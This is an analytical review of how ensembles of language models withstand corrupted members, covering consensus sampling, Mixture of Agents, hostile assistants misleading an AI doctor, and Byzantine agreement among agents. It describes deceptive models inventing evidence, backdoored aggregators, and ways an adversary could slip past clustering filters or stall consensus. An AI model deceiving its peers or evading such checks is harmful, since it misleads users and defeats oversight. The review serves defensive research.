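The paper's argument does not establish even that Z is above zero. It relies on at least s − f members giving an answer a nonzero probability, where f is the number of corrupted members. In a group of three with s = 2 and f = 1, s − f is only one member, but Z is zero unless at least two members give the same answer a nonzero probability. Language models normally give every possible text a nonzero probability, which would make Z positive, but many developers cut off the least likely tokens, and then the probability of a text can be exactly zero.

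Adding members does not solve the problem either, because a larger group with the same corrupted share can push Z lower. Take the most favourable case for the method, in which the honest members are identical, and let them have a majority of one, so that n = 2s − 1. If the corrupted members give no probability to anything that the honest members write, the s smallest values for each honest answer are s − 1 zeros and one honest probability. Z is then 1/s. Even with R = n, the most attempts that the bound allows, the chance of entering the trace phase is

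(1 − 1/s)^(2s − 1),

which is 12.5% for three members, 13.2% for five, and about 13.5% for very large groups. With fewer attempts, or honest members that differ from one another, it can only be higher.

The trace phase often returns the wrong answer in these runs. If all the corrupted members put their whole probability on the same U, a group of three returns U 9.3% of the time, a group of five 9.0%, and a very large group about 7%. The honest members never write U, so n times their average risk is zero, and the safety property allows only a negligible chance of U. As printed, the algorithm therefore lacks the safety property that Cui and colleagues claim for it. Ordinary consensus sampling would never return U here.

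The number of attempts also affects the two guarantees differently. In consensus sampling, making fewer attempts strengthens the bound on risk but leads to more abstentions. In reliable consensus sampling, making fewer attempts tightens the first term but sends more runs into the trace phase, for which the proof gives no safety guarantee.

### A simulation with perturbed models

The experiments in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* are simulations. Cui and colleagues represented honest members with the output distributions of three Qwen models, one of them a safety classifier, on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. They perturbed those distributions to represent corrupted members. They set s to the smallest majority, increased the group size with the number of attempts, and reported results from 8,000 repetitions.

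Their main measure is the *safe rate*, the share of runs in which the group returns an honest member's answer. They do not check whether an answer is harmful, because they consider such judgements subjective and impossible to prove correct. Abstentions and answers from corrupted members both count against the safe rate.

The table gives their averages over all settings. The share of runs that ended with a corrupted member's answer is 100% minus the safe and abstention rates. The last column gives the safe rate among delivered answers.

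| Setting and method | Honest member's answer | Corrupted member's answer | No answer | Honest share of delivered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest majority, original | 20.39% | 7.82% | 71.79% | 72.3% |
| Honest majority, reliable | 82.88% | 17.12% | 0% | 82.9% |
| Half corrupted, original | 15.83% | 11.65% | 72.52% | 57.6% |
| Half corrupted, reliable | 81.49% | 18.51% | 0% | 81.5% |
| Collusion, original | 1.45% | 15.60% | 82.95% | 8.5% |
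| Collusion, reliable | 67.90% | 32.10% | 0% | 67.9% |

Cui and colleagues emphasise the rise in the safe rate, from an average of 12.56% to 77.42%. Much of that rise comes from answering where consensus sampling would abstain. Picking a member at random from a group with an honest majority would give a safe rate above 50%, more than twice what consensus sampling achieves here, but that would not make random choice safer. A more useful comparison is between 82.88% and the random rule's safe rate, which is a little over 50% when the majority is small. The new method seems to improve on random choice against these particular simulated adversaries.

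Which figures matter to a deployer depends on what happens after an abstention. If a person or another trusted system takes over, the shares of all runs are the right figures. By that measure, the new method delivers about twice as many answers from corrupted members (17.1% of runs compared with 7.8%, or 32.1% compared with 15.6% under collusion). If users ask again until they get an answer, the shares of delivered answers matter more, and the new method does better on those. At the average rates in the table, a user of consensus sampling would need about 3.5 tries to get an answer, and corrupted members would have written 28% of the answers.

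Both methods make the same R attempts, so the new method enters the trace phase as often as consensus sampling abstains, which is in 72% of runs with an honest majority and 83% under collusion. The term treated as negligible in the proof therefore applies to most runs.

In these simulations, the trace phase still chose fairly well. By subtraction, about 87% of the answers it returned were written by an honest member when the majority was honest, and about 80% under collusion. This suggests that the simulated corrupted members withheld probability from safe answers but did not concentrate it on a single unsafe one. If they had, the final step would have favoured that answer.

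The safe rate of 81.49% for a half-corrupted group also reflects the simulated adversary. Suppose every honest member always gives one answer and every corrupted member always gives another. Because the two sides are equal in number, there is no way to tell from the probabilities which is honest, so a rule that treats members alike and always answers must return the corrupted side's answer half the time. A competent adversary could therefore hold any such rule to a safe rate of 50%.

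### Who wrote the answer and whether it is harmful

The safe rate can also make consensus sampling look worse than it is, because it counts every answer written by a corrupted member as a failure, even a harmless one. In the earlier example where the corrupted member always writes the harmless answer A, that member writes about 35% of the delivered answers. An honest member might have written the same answers word for word.

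A similar effect probably explains the very low figure of 8.5% under collusion. When corrupted members give the honest members' answers almost no probability, the group rejects most of those answers. Most of the text it still accepts was generated by a corrupted member and is also reasonably probable under the honest members. The risk bound covers this text too.

An answer from the trace phase has no such protection, because the group has by definition already rejected it. An honest member may well have written it, but if a corrupted member did, nothing limits how harmful it can be. The two methods could therefore have the same safe rate but cause quite different amounts of harm, and the experiments do not measure harm in either.

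Cui and colleagues report an average latency 8.31% lower than that of consensus sampling, but the algorithm cannot be the reason, because their method performs the same attempts and then sometimes does extra work. That work is at most on the order of n² log n simple operations, which take very little time compared with generating text, so it is fair to say the two methods run at about the same speed. They also found that for a fixed group size, the safe rate often peaks at an intermediate number of attempts. They have no theory that predicts the peak's location, so a developer would have to search for it, and an adversary that changes tactics could move it.

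### Excluding suspected members

Consensus sampling does not adjust after mistakes, so Cui and colleagues add a feedback step. For each delivered answer, the system records which member gave it the highest probability. If someone later judges the answer unsafe, the system excludes that member from sampling on similar tasks. The calculation is ordinary record-keeping, but the paper explains the idea through an analogy with quantum entanglement, in which a verdict on one member changes what we should believe about the others.

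About 90% of the members that this step flagged as corrupted in the simulations actually were. The other 10% were honest, and wrongly excluding even one honest member can eliminate a small group's honest majority. In a group of five with three honest members, for example, excluding one of them leaves two honest members and two corrupted ones.

The feedback step also depends on somebody recognising the harm, so hidden messages that no inspector can detect would never trigger an exclusion. It is more useful against harms that come to light later, such as a security hole that somebody eventually exploits. Even then, a backdoored member stays in the group until its first harmful answer has gone out.

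Corrupted members could try to frame honest ones by understating their own probability for a harmful answer, so that an honest member appears to have given it the highest probability. Cui and colleagues require that members cannot later deny or alter the probabilities they reported, and suggest enforcing this with a blockchain. A tamper-proof record would not stop a member from reporting a false probability in the first place.

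### Tossing a coin, or asking for scores

One variant tosses a coin after the last failed attempt and either abstains or enters the trace phase. This is safer than always entering the trace phase, because abstaining half the time halves that phase's contribution to unsafe answers, although Cui and colleagues describe the variant as giving up some safety for efficiency. With their averages for an honest majority, a fair coin would give about 36% abstentions and 12.5% answers from corrupted members, halfway between the two methods.

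Another variant is for models whose providers do not reveal probabilities. Each member scores every candidate, and the scores replace the probabilities. Cui and colleagues suggest using it for mathematics, medicine and programming as well as safety, but present no tests of it.

Replacing probabilities with scores would also remove the basis of the guarantee. A member's probabilities must add up to one, so it can raise the probability of one answer only by lowering that of others. If members gave scores instead, a corrupted one could give every unsafe candidate the top score. A score also has no fixed relation to the chance that the member writes the answer, so the cancellation in the consensus sampling proof would no longer work. The method would be closer to a panel of judges with an unusual way of combining scores.

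### When an abstention is better than an answer

Cui and colleagues argue that a group also has to do ordinary work, such as solving mathematical problems, writing programs and diagnosing patients, and that abstaining from such work is unacceptable. Their argument is convincing for a coding assistant that refuses 72% of harmless requests, but diagnosis is a strange example because a doctor can take over when the group abstains.

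*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) argues, by contrast, that a deployed system of medical models needs reliable abstention so that questions it cannot answer go to a clinician. It cites evidence that leading models almost never abstain when they should. Its method, ProbeGuard, examines groups that have discussed a question until they all agree. Because a unanimous vote is little evidence that the answer is right, ProbeGuard checks whether the members' reasons support one another and then shows the group retrieved counter-evidence. It answers only where it can certify a limit on the error rate among the questions it answers.

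Counter-evidence changed the group's answer in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where the consensus was wrong, and in 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it was right. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning that the consensus may be wrong, but most wrong answers did not change. These errors also came from honest models, and a corrupted member that knew about the check could keep its answer despite the counter-evidence.

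The choice between the two sampling methods depends on how much worse a corrupted member's answer is than an abstention. Suppose an honest member's answer has a loss of 0, an abstention a loss of 1, and a corrupted member's answer a loss of C. With an honest majority, the simulation's averages give an expected loss of 0.718 + 0.078C for consensus sampling and 0.171C for the new method. Consensus sampling therefore has the lower expected loss once C exceeds about 7.7. Under collusion, that threshold falls to about 5.

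A bad answer to a casual question may well do less harm than five abstentions, but one planted security hole in code that will run on a company's servers can easily do more harm than passing eight requests to a programmer. These thresholds rest on the assumptions that every answer from a corrupted member is equally harmful and that the adversary is no stronger than the simulated one. If an adversary concentrated its probability on one unsafe answer, the new method would return more unsafe answers and the threshold would be lower.

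Tossing a coin to choose between the two methods is never better than always using the one with the lower expected loss, because the coin toss's expected loss is a weighted average of theirs. A developer who needs an answer every time would do better to send the failed cases to a model or person outside the group. Even a weak model is a reasonable choice if the developer has good reason to trust it, because the trace phase has to choose among candidates that the group has just rejected, and a corrupted member may have written any of them.

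## A final model that reads the others' answers

Voting, averaging and consensus sampling apply a fixed rule to the members' outputs. Many systems instead give the outputs to another model, the *aggregator*, which writes the answer. This works for any kind of text, and the aggregator can combine the best parts of several drafts.

The margin rule for votes no longer applies when a final model reads the others' answers, because changing a single text can reverse the final model's answer even if nine members out of ten are honest. A corrupted member's influence depends on how persuasive its text is, where the member sits in the chain, and how much the final model can check for itself.

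### Mixture of Agents

Wang and colleagues introduced Mixture of Agents in 2024. It arranges models in layers, and each layer reads what the previous one wrote. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested how it copes with deceptive members. Their group has seven seats:

1. Three models answer the user's question separately.
2. Three models each read the question and all three answers, and write a new answer.
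3. The aggregator reads the question and the three new answers, and writes the final one.

In the standard version, WizardLM-2-8x22B, Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x22B fill both of the first two layers, and Llama-3.1-70B is also the aggregator.

Wolf and colleagues ran one of their tests on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 ordinary user requests. A judge model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers. Llama-3.1-70B scored 38.1% alone and 49.2% when it could read the group's answers, with the larger Llama-3.1-405B as one of the second-layer members. When the 405B model was made deceptive, the score fell to 37.9%, so one member out of seven cancelled the group's entire benefit.

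The deceptive member argued against the answers it had read and could invent evidence. Asked about soil for cacti, it cited a made-up researcher and made-up studies in favour of clay and silt, while both honest members in the same layer recommended well-drained mixes with sand. The aggregator had no way to look up the studies. It described the subject as still under debate and suggested a mix with some clay and silt, although its instructions warned that some of the answers might be wrong. When asked how many of 12 eggs remain after dropping two and eating five, the deceptive member argued for 5.8, but the aggregator could do the subtraction itself and still answered five.

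With Mixtral as the aggregator, the honest group scored 48.3%. Making one, two or all three second-layer members deceptive reduced this to 43.8%, 38.1% and 24.7%. With all three deceptive, Mixtral scored 13 points lower than it did answering alone.

A larger aggregator reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. One deceptive Mixtral lowered the score by 6.2 points when the aggregator was the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and by 4.5 points when it was either the 70B or the 405B version.

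Wolf and colleagues also conclude that stronger models make more dangerous deceivers, but their evidence is mixed. The 405B Llama lowered the group's win rate by 11.3 points, the 8B Llama by 7.0, and Mixtral, though much larger than the 8B Llama, by only 4.5. These win rates have standard errors of about 1.5 points, so the difference between the last two could be chance. Model family may also matter, since both Llama deceivers were writing for a Llama aggregator. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, found that adversaries built on Qwen2.5 14B often misled Qwen models more than adversaries built on GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is generally more capable.

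### When the aggregator cannot see the evidence

The other test used 500 hard multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The members read the passage, but the aggregator did not. Wolf and colleagues told the honest members the correct answer and asked them to give hints without stating it. The test therefore measures whose hints the aggregator follows and provides little evidence of how well the members read.

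There were two kinds of deceiver. A *promoter* received a wrong answer marked as correct and argued for it in good faith. An *opposer* also argued against the correct answer and did not have to stick to the passage.

The table shows the percentage of questions the group answered correctly. When there was one deceiver, it was in the second layer. When there were three, two were in the first layer and one was in the second, and when there were four, two were in each layer.

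| Deceivers out of six | Promoters, 70B aggregator | Opposers, 8B aggregator | Opposers, 70B aggregator | Opposers, 405B aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.4% | 98.2% | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 96.4% | 71.8% | 87.8% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 78.6% | 23.0% | 39.2% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 12.7% | 29.4% | 34.3% |
| 6 | 27.2% | 4.4% | 8.2% | 8.4% |

The three aggregators, in order of size, were right 32.7%, 46.2% and 45.9% of the time when given neither the passage nor any hints. Three opposers out of six were enough to make each do worse than it did without help. Larger aggregators were more robust on this task, but most of the improvement came between 8B and 70B.

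Whether a group had one deceiver or three, the aggregator read answers from two honest members and one deceptive member. Yet adding two opposers to the first layer cut the 70B aggregator's accuracy from 87.8% to 39.2%. These opposers affected the aggregator through the second layer.

Wolf and colleagues examined this by moving three deceivers around the group, with the 70B aggregator:

| Position of the three deceivers | Promoters | Opposers |
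|---|---|---|
| All in the first layer | 66.7% | 23.2% |
| Two in the first, one in the second | 78.6% | 39.2% |
| One in the first, two in the second | 78.0% | 44.8% |
| All in the second layer | 87.2% | 64.2% |
| All in the second layer, ignoring the first layer's answers | 32.0% | 9.0% |

The top row is the most worrying. The aggregator read answers only from honest members who had the passage and knew the correct answer, but with opposers in the first layer, the group was right less than a quarter of the time. The honest members had instructions to consider the earlier answers, and they evidently passed on enough of the false arguments to mislead the aggregator.

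In the fourth row, deceivers do less damage in the second layer only because they read honest answers first, which weakened their deception. An adversary with full control of a member would ignore those answers, as in the last row, and the second layer then becomes the most damaging position.

### Splitting the text between members

Members are harder to replace or contradict when each holds different information. Wolf and colleagues gave each member a different excerpt of the passage. With Mixtral as the aggregator, one opposer in the second layer that ignored earlier answers cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. (The paper elsewhere gives 97.2% for the honest group.) The aggregator chose the opposer's preferred answer on 49.6% of the questions. A majority vote in that layer would have withstood the opposer, because two of the three members had the correct answer.

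*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) reports a similar fall in groups that share testimony and then vote. With one deceiver, the share of runs that reached a true majority dropped from 72.5% to 14.2%.

Wolf and colleagues then removed the deceiver from the second layer, along with its excerpt:

| Aggregator and deceiver | Deceiver present | Deceiver removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, promoter | 82.6% | 97.8% |
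| Llama 70B, opposer | 68.5% | 94.0% |
| Mixtral, promoter | 70.2% | 96.4% |
| Mixtral, opposer | 44.3% | 89.4% |

Losing the excerpt did far less harm than keeping the deceiver. But the test probably understates the harm of losing an excerpt, because the remaining members already had the answer. In a real task, the removed member might have had the only excerpt containing the relevant fact.

### Four defences

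Wolf and colleagues propose four defences, partly inspired by the elections of the Doge of Venice, which alternated votes with random draws to limit any faction's influence. All four are applied to the answers before the aggregator reads them.

- *Dropout and Vote* runs the aggregator on every possible subset of the three answers, seven in all, and takes the most common result.
- *Dropout and Cluster* also produces the seven results, but sorts them into two clusters by similarity of meaning, discards the smaller cluster, and gives the rest to the aggregator for a final answer.
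- *Cluster and Filter* sorts the three members' answers themselves into two clusters and discards the smaller one. It needs only one run of the aggregator.
- *Cluster and Prompt* keeps all three answers but tells the aggregator how they cluster.

The table shows results with one deceiver in the second layer. The reading tests use split passages and an opposer, and the AlpacaEval column uses the deceptive 405B Llama.

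| Defence | Reading, Mixtral aggregator | Reading, Llama 70B aggregator | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest group, no defence | 92% | 95% | 49.2% |
| One deceiver, no defence | 44% | 69% | 37.9% |
| Dropout and Vote | 61% | 82% | not applicable |
| Dropout and Cluster | 80% | 90% | 50.1% |
| Cluster and Prompt | 55% | 77% | not applied |
| Cluster and Filter | 82% | 90% | 50.2% |

Cluster and Filter needs the least compute and does about as well as any other method. Removing the answer that differs from the rest helps much more than pointing it out to the aggregator.

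Dropout and Vote does not restore the margin guarantee of majority voting, although it also ends in a vote. With three members, each member appears in four of the seven subsets, and with five members, in 16 of 31. The share is always more than half, so a deceiver that wins in every subset it appears in also wins the vote, however many honest members there are. Wolf and colleagues calculate that the vote is right with probability 1 − p³, where p is the chance that the deceiver succeeds in a subset that also contains an honest answer. This assumes that the three such subsets fail independently. If p were the 56% failure rate of the undefended Mixtral group, accuracy would be about 83%, well above the measured 61%. An argument that works in one subset probably works in the others too, and in two of the three subsets it faces only one honest answer.

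A developer could restore the margin by having the aggregator read each answer separately and then taking a vote on the three results. A deceptive model in the second layer would then affect only one of the three votes, but the aggregator could no longer compare the answers.

The two clustering methods that discard answers rely on deceptive text being noticeably different from honest text. In these tests it was, because the deceivers argued openly against the others. An adversary who knew about the filter could copy an honest answer and change only a dose or a line of code, which might barely affect the measured overall similarity. Sorting three answers into two clusters also means discarding one even when all three are honest, and that one may be the only correct answer.

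All four defences rely on deceivers being a minority of the last layer before the aggregator. If two of that layer's three members collude, Cluster and Filter may well remove the honest one. Cluster and Filter would also do little against three opposers in the first layer, because in that case the text that misled the aggregator came from honest members.

### An AI doctor with hostile assistants

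An adversary who controls several models can have them all repeat the same claim. Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025), in *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, simulated an AI doctor that answers a patient's question after hearing from several AI assistants. The assistants were all adversarial and recommended the same wrong treatment, citing vague safety concerns and updated protocols. In one example, four assistants advised replacing lisinopril, a standard blood pressure drug, with hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and the doctor prescribed hydroxyzine.

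The study compared three kinds of doctor, using Grok 4 Fast and Llama-3.3-70B. A scripted doctor accepted any recommendation that more than three assistants shared. A second doctor was told to respect the majority's opinion, and a neutral doctor had no instructions about consensus. Bashir and colleagues first tried single questions with two, four and six assistants, and both models showed the same pattern at both randomness settings. They then ran 50 questions with four assistants, mainly on Llama.

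| Doctor | 2 assistants | 4 assistants | 6 assistants | Wrong prescriptions, 50 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | 100% |
| Told to respect consensus | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | 98% |
| Neutral | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 98% |
| Told to respect consensus, with verifier | Correct | Correct | Correct | 0% |

The scripted doctor's row follows from its own rule, so it is not evidence about language models. The neutral doctor's row is hard to interpret. This doctor was not told to follow the others, yet it failed with two assistants while the consensus-following doctor did not, which seems odd. The scoring probably explains the difference. Any departure from the reference answer counted as a successful attack, even a different dose of the right drug, and the neutral doctor often got doses wrong. The paper gives no score for this doctor without hostile assistants,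 so it is unclear how many of its errors the attack caused.

The doctor told to respect consensus resisted two hostile assistants but gave in to four. Bashir and colleagues did not test three, so the tipping point could be three or four. The adversary controlled every member except the doctor, so the attackers were a large majority. With two hostile assistants, a vote among all three members would have chosen the wrong treatment, but the doctor still answered correctly.

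The verifier checked the doctor's prescription against trusted guidelines and replaced it if the two differed. Its perfect score is weak evidence, because it used the same reference answers as the scoring. A hospital that already had the right prescription for every patient would not need the doctor or the assistants. A real verifier would have to work from general guidelines and patient records, and might catch a wrong drug more reliably than a wrong dose.

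The study is small and scripted. ChatGPT generated the questions and answers, and the assistants did not adapt to the doctor's replies. Bashir and colleagues describe it as early evidence and a proof of concept.

### One persuasive member or several that agree

Ko and colleagues used one set-up to test both argument, which the lone deceiver in Mixture of Agents had to rely on, and repetition, which was largely how the assistants won. One model gave the final answer after reading short answers from five others, of which zero to five argued for the same wrong option. The questions covered social bias, academic knowledge and the choice of software tools.

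Most models' accuracy held up with one or two adversaries but collapsed at three, when the adversaries became a majority. With five, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B and Claude 3.5 Haiku declined steadily from the first adversary. The final model was instructed to base its choice on the others' responses, which probably made it more compliant than a model instructed to solve the problem itself.

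In this test, the typical aggregator behaved rather like a majority vote, but a single adversary could gain influence by writing more. When the adversary's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 percentage points on bias questions where the text contained the answer. Claims of expertise and formal-looking logic also swayed the 14B model but had little extra effect on the 7B model. A developer can easily limit how long each member's answer is, but the long argument in the cactus example suggests this would also limit what honest members can explain.

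Some models resist even a unanimous group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) had models read seven peers and varied how many of them were allies that opposed the wrong answer:

| Size of the reading model | No allies | 2 allies | 4 allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4B parameters | 27.8% | 25.2% | 3.5% |
| 7B to 14B | 10.4% | 11.5% | 2.9% |
| 27B and above | 7.1% | 4.3% | 0.3% |

The figures are the rates at which models conformed to the wrong answer. When all seven peers were wrong, a vote would always fail, but the large models conformed only 7.1% of the time. An aggregator can therefore do much better or much worse than a vote, depending on whether it can judge the question itself. In the reading test it could not, and one model's answer was enough to sway it.

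Agreement among honest members is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that wrong peers were more effective at misleading a model that was right than correct peers were at fixing one that was wrong. Labels of authority made models more likely to choose the endorsed answer, whether or not it was correct. The paper recommends that a model check the others' answers against the input, as it would any claim, and that developers give a member extra weight only if it has a proven record.

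### Tests on newer models

The Mixture of Agents study used only models from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with the leading models of 2026, so its numbers may be out of date. Related evidence suggests that the weakness persists, though. Ko and colleagues found the same collapse at three adversaries when the final model was o4-mini, which reasons before it answers.

*Agent Q-Mix* (2026) made one of three agents adversarial in several systems built on GPT-OSS-120B. Accuracy on academic questions fell by 8.57 points in a debate system, 10 points in two others, and 2.86 points in a system that had learned which agents should communicate. These designs differ from Mixture of Agents, so the figures are not directly comparable.

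Newer agents are also vulnerable to false information from sources other than their peers. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fed five frontier agents corrupted tool outputs in more than 11,000 runs. Agents that resisted one of the two types of attack were often more vulnerable to the other.

### When the final model is corrupted

An adversary who controls the aggregator writes the result directly, whatever the size of the group, and none of Wolf and colleagues' defences helps.

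A group of this kind can therefore be no safer from takeover than its aggregator alone, and the extra members give an adversary more ways to attack it. If each of seven seats had an independent 5% chance of being corrupted, the adversary would control the aggregator 5% of the time and at least one seat 30% of the time. One corrupted member usually would not change the result of a vote, but it may change an aggregator's answer. The seats in Wolf and colleagues' standard group are not independent, because Llama-3.1-70B fills three of them. Anyone who planted a backdoor in that model would control the aggregator and one member in each layer below it.

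An adversary who controls only one member can also control the final answer if the aggregator adopts that member's result unchecked. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) examined records of agent systems in which a coordinating model delegates parts of a task. In 78 of the records (53.1%), the coordinator accepted a result without a quorum or cross-check. This figure counts missing safeguards, not attacks. In one case, the coordinator planned four searches and then answered from memory without running any.

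Using several aggregators and voting on their answers would protect against one corrupted aggregator. It would protect less against a persuasive false argument from one of the models whose answers they read, because every aggregator would see the same argument.

A separate verifier helps only if the adversary does not control it, and the harm a corrupted verifier can do depends on its powers. The verifier in the AI doctor study could replace the prescription, so an adversary who corrupted it could write any prescription. If a verifier can only block answers, an adversary who corrupts it can block the group's answers or let a bad one through, but would still need to control or influence the aggregator to produce that bad answer.

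## Agents that exchange answers over several rounds

In some groups with no final model, the members read one another's answers, revise their own, and repeat until they agree or run out of rounds. This lets a corrupted member react to what the honest members say and tell different members different things, neither of which it can do in a single vote.

### Three generals and one traitor

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) worked out how much harm a member can do by telling different members different things. In their setup, generals camped around an enemy city communicate only by messenger, and some are traitors. A commander sends each lieutenant an order to attack or retreat. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order he sent.

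With three generals, a single traitor defeats any method. Suppose Lieutenant 1 is loyal. The commander tells him to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander said "retreat". There are two possible explanations:

- The commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is lying. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because his loyal commander ordered it.
- The commander is the traitor and gave the lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 2 is truthfully passing on what he heard.

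Lieutenant 1 can't tell which is true, so he has to attack in both cases. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 has heard "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from Lieutenant 1. By the same reasoning, he has to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. Further messages don't help if the traitor stays consistent.

A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes the commander's order on to the other two and then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies against one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three versions, so they reach the same decision. (If the versions have no majority, everyone retreats.)

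Tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals, so the traitors must be fewer than a third. Lamport and colleagues prove this by reducing larger groups to the group of three. If some method let 3f generals withstand f traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of f generals. A single traitor among the three would control only f parts, so the method would work for three generals, which is impossible. They also show that it is no easier to agree approximately, for example on an attack time to within ten minutes.

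A trusted vote counter lowers the required group size from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1, where f is the number of corrupted members. Each member sends one vote to the counter, which announces one result to everyone, so a corrupted member cannot show different votes to different members. If the honest members all vote the same way, they win whenever they outnumber the corrupted ones. A group with a trusted counter therefore needs three members to withstand one corrupted member and seven to withstand three, compared with four and ten without a counter.

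Signatures that nobody can forge also help. If the commander signs both "attack" and "retreat", the lieutenants can compare the two orders and see that he is a traitor. With signatures, Lamport and colleagues' method gets all loyal generals to follow the same order no matter how many traitors there are. But when the members vote on their own answers, the honest ones still need to outnumber the corrupted ones, or they will lose the vote.

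More than two thirds of Castro and Liskov's servers must be honest, because signatures are not enough when messages can be late by an unknown amount. If f of the n members are corrupted, they may stay silent forever, so a member must be able to decide after hearing from n − f. Two members may hear from different sets of n − f, and these sets are only certain to share n − 2f members. At least one shared member must be honest to prevent two conflicting decisions, so n − 2f must be greater than f.

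A developer who runs every member can avoid the one-third limit by having one program post each message to the whole group. That program acts as the trusted counter, so whoever controls it controls the result. The limit matters mostly when separate parties run the members and have no intermediary they all trust.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

Even when corrupted members make up less than a third of the group, the honest members may agree on a bad answer. Lamport and colleagues argue that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost equally divided, and that neither decision could then be called bad. That is reasonable for a battle plan, but honest language models may be almost equally divided on a question with a right answer.

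In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) found an example in their own protocol, which has language-model agents judge a claim and sign the result. Eight honest agents split five to three in favour of "insufficient" over "support". Two corrupted agents then voted "support", tying the vote, and the protocol's published tie rule favoured "support". A valid certificate takes 2f + 1 signatures, or five when f is two, so the five supporters were enough to certify the result. Two corrupted agents out of ten, well below a third, thus made the honest minority's verdict the group's certified verdict.

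This result did not violate any of the protocol's proven guarantees, because none of the theorems covered this case. The paper's fix is to certify a verdict only if it leads by at least one vote. This lowered the share of rounds that ended in a certificate by at most two percentage points. The two corrupted agents could still force a tie, but the group would then abstain instead of certifying the minority's verdict.

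### Groups that never settle

These proofs assume that honest members follow the procedure exactly, which language models often fail to do. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested this with a game in which the agents had no reason to prefer any particular result. Each honest agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short justification, saw everyone else's proposals, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as a success only if all the honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

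Even with no corrupted agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Warning Qwen3-14B agents that some of the others might be malicious lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although none were.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four corrupted agents to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran each setting 25 times. Even one corrupted agent sharply reduced the success rate. Most failures were timeouts, and the groups seldom stopped on an invalid result.

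This result leaves open whether corrupted agents can steer a group. The agents tested were instructed to prevent agreement, and a timeout counted as a win for them, so they had no reason to push for a particular number. With only 25 runs, an outcome that never occurs could still have a true rate of up to about 13%. The adversary was also weaker than Lamport and colleagues' traitors because it had to send everybody the same message.

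The rules of the game also made stalling easy. The corrupted agents could vote to continue every time, which left the honest agents to supply all the votes needed to stop:

| Corrupted agents | Total agents | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents who can hesitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

With three or four corrupted agents, one uncertain honest agent was enough to keep the game going. The honest agents' instructions may have added to their uncertainty by giving two different conditions for winning. In one line, all agents had to propose the same value, which never happens if a corrupted agent refuses to agree, while in another only the honest agents had to match.

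Ordinary software could reach agreement in this game in one round. Every agent sees the same opening proposals, so a program that took their median would give every honest agent the same result. A corrupted minority could influence that median, but only within the range of the honest proposals. A developer would therefore do better to let the models propose answers and use a fixed procedure to reach agreement.

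Berdoz and colleagues tested only two sizes of one model family and one corrupted strategy, so other models and rules may do better. Xu and colleagues cite *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) for the similar result that language-model agents fail to converge in settings where classical theory guarantees they will.

### An insider that plans ahead

The corrupted agents in that game only followed a hostile prompt. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompted insider with one trained to keep the honest agents apart over several rounds. Three honest GPT-4o agents had to gather at the same point on a line within ten rounds. Only the honest agents' positions counted, so the insider could succeed only by influencing them.

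| Fourth agent | Runs in which the honest agents agreed |
|---|---|
| Honest | 95% |
| Insider with a hostile prompt | 86% |
| Trained insider | 83% |

Each figure is an average over 500 runs, so the drop from 95% is clear, but the gap between the two insiders could be due to chance. The effect also varied across the mixes of temperaments that Sun and colleagues gave the honest agents. In one mix, the trained insider lowered agreement from 100% to 72%, while in another, agreement was higher with the insider (96%) than without it (82%). The researchers call the results preliminary. A planning insider seems able to disrupt groups that usually agree, but in this simple task most groups still agreed.

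### Trusting the most confident member

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence called CP-WBFT, which gives more weight to more confident members. Each member states an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, then adopts the answer of any neighbour more confident than itself. Finally, the group selects the answer with the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

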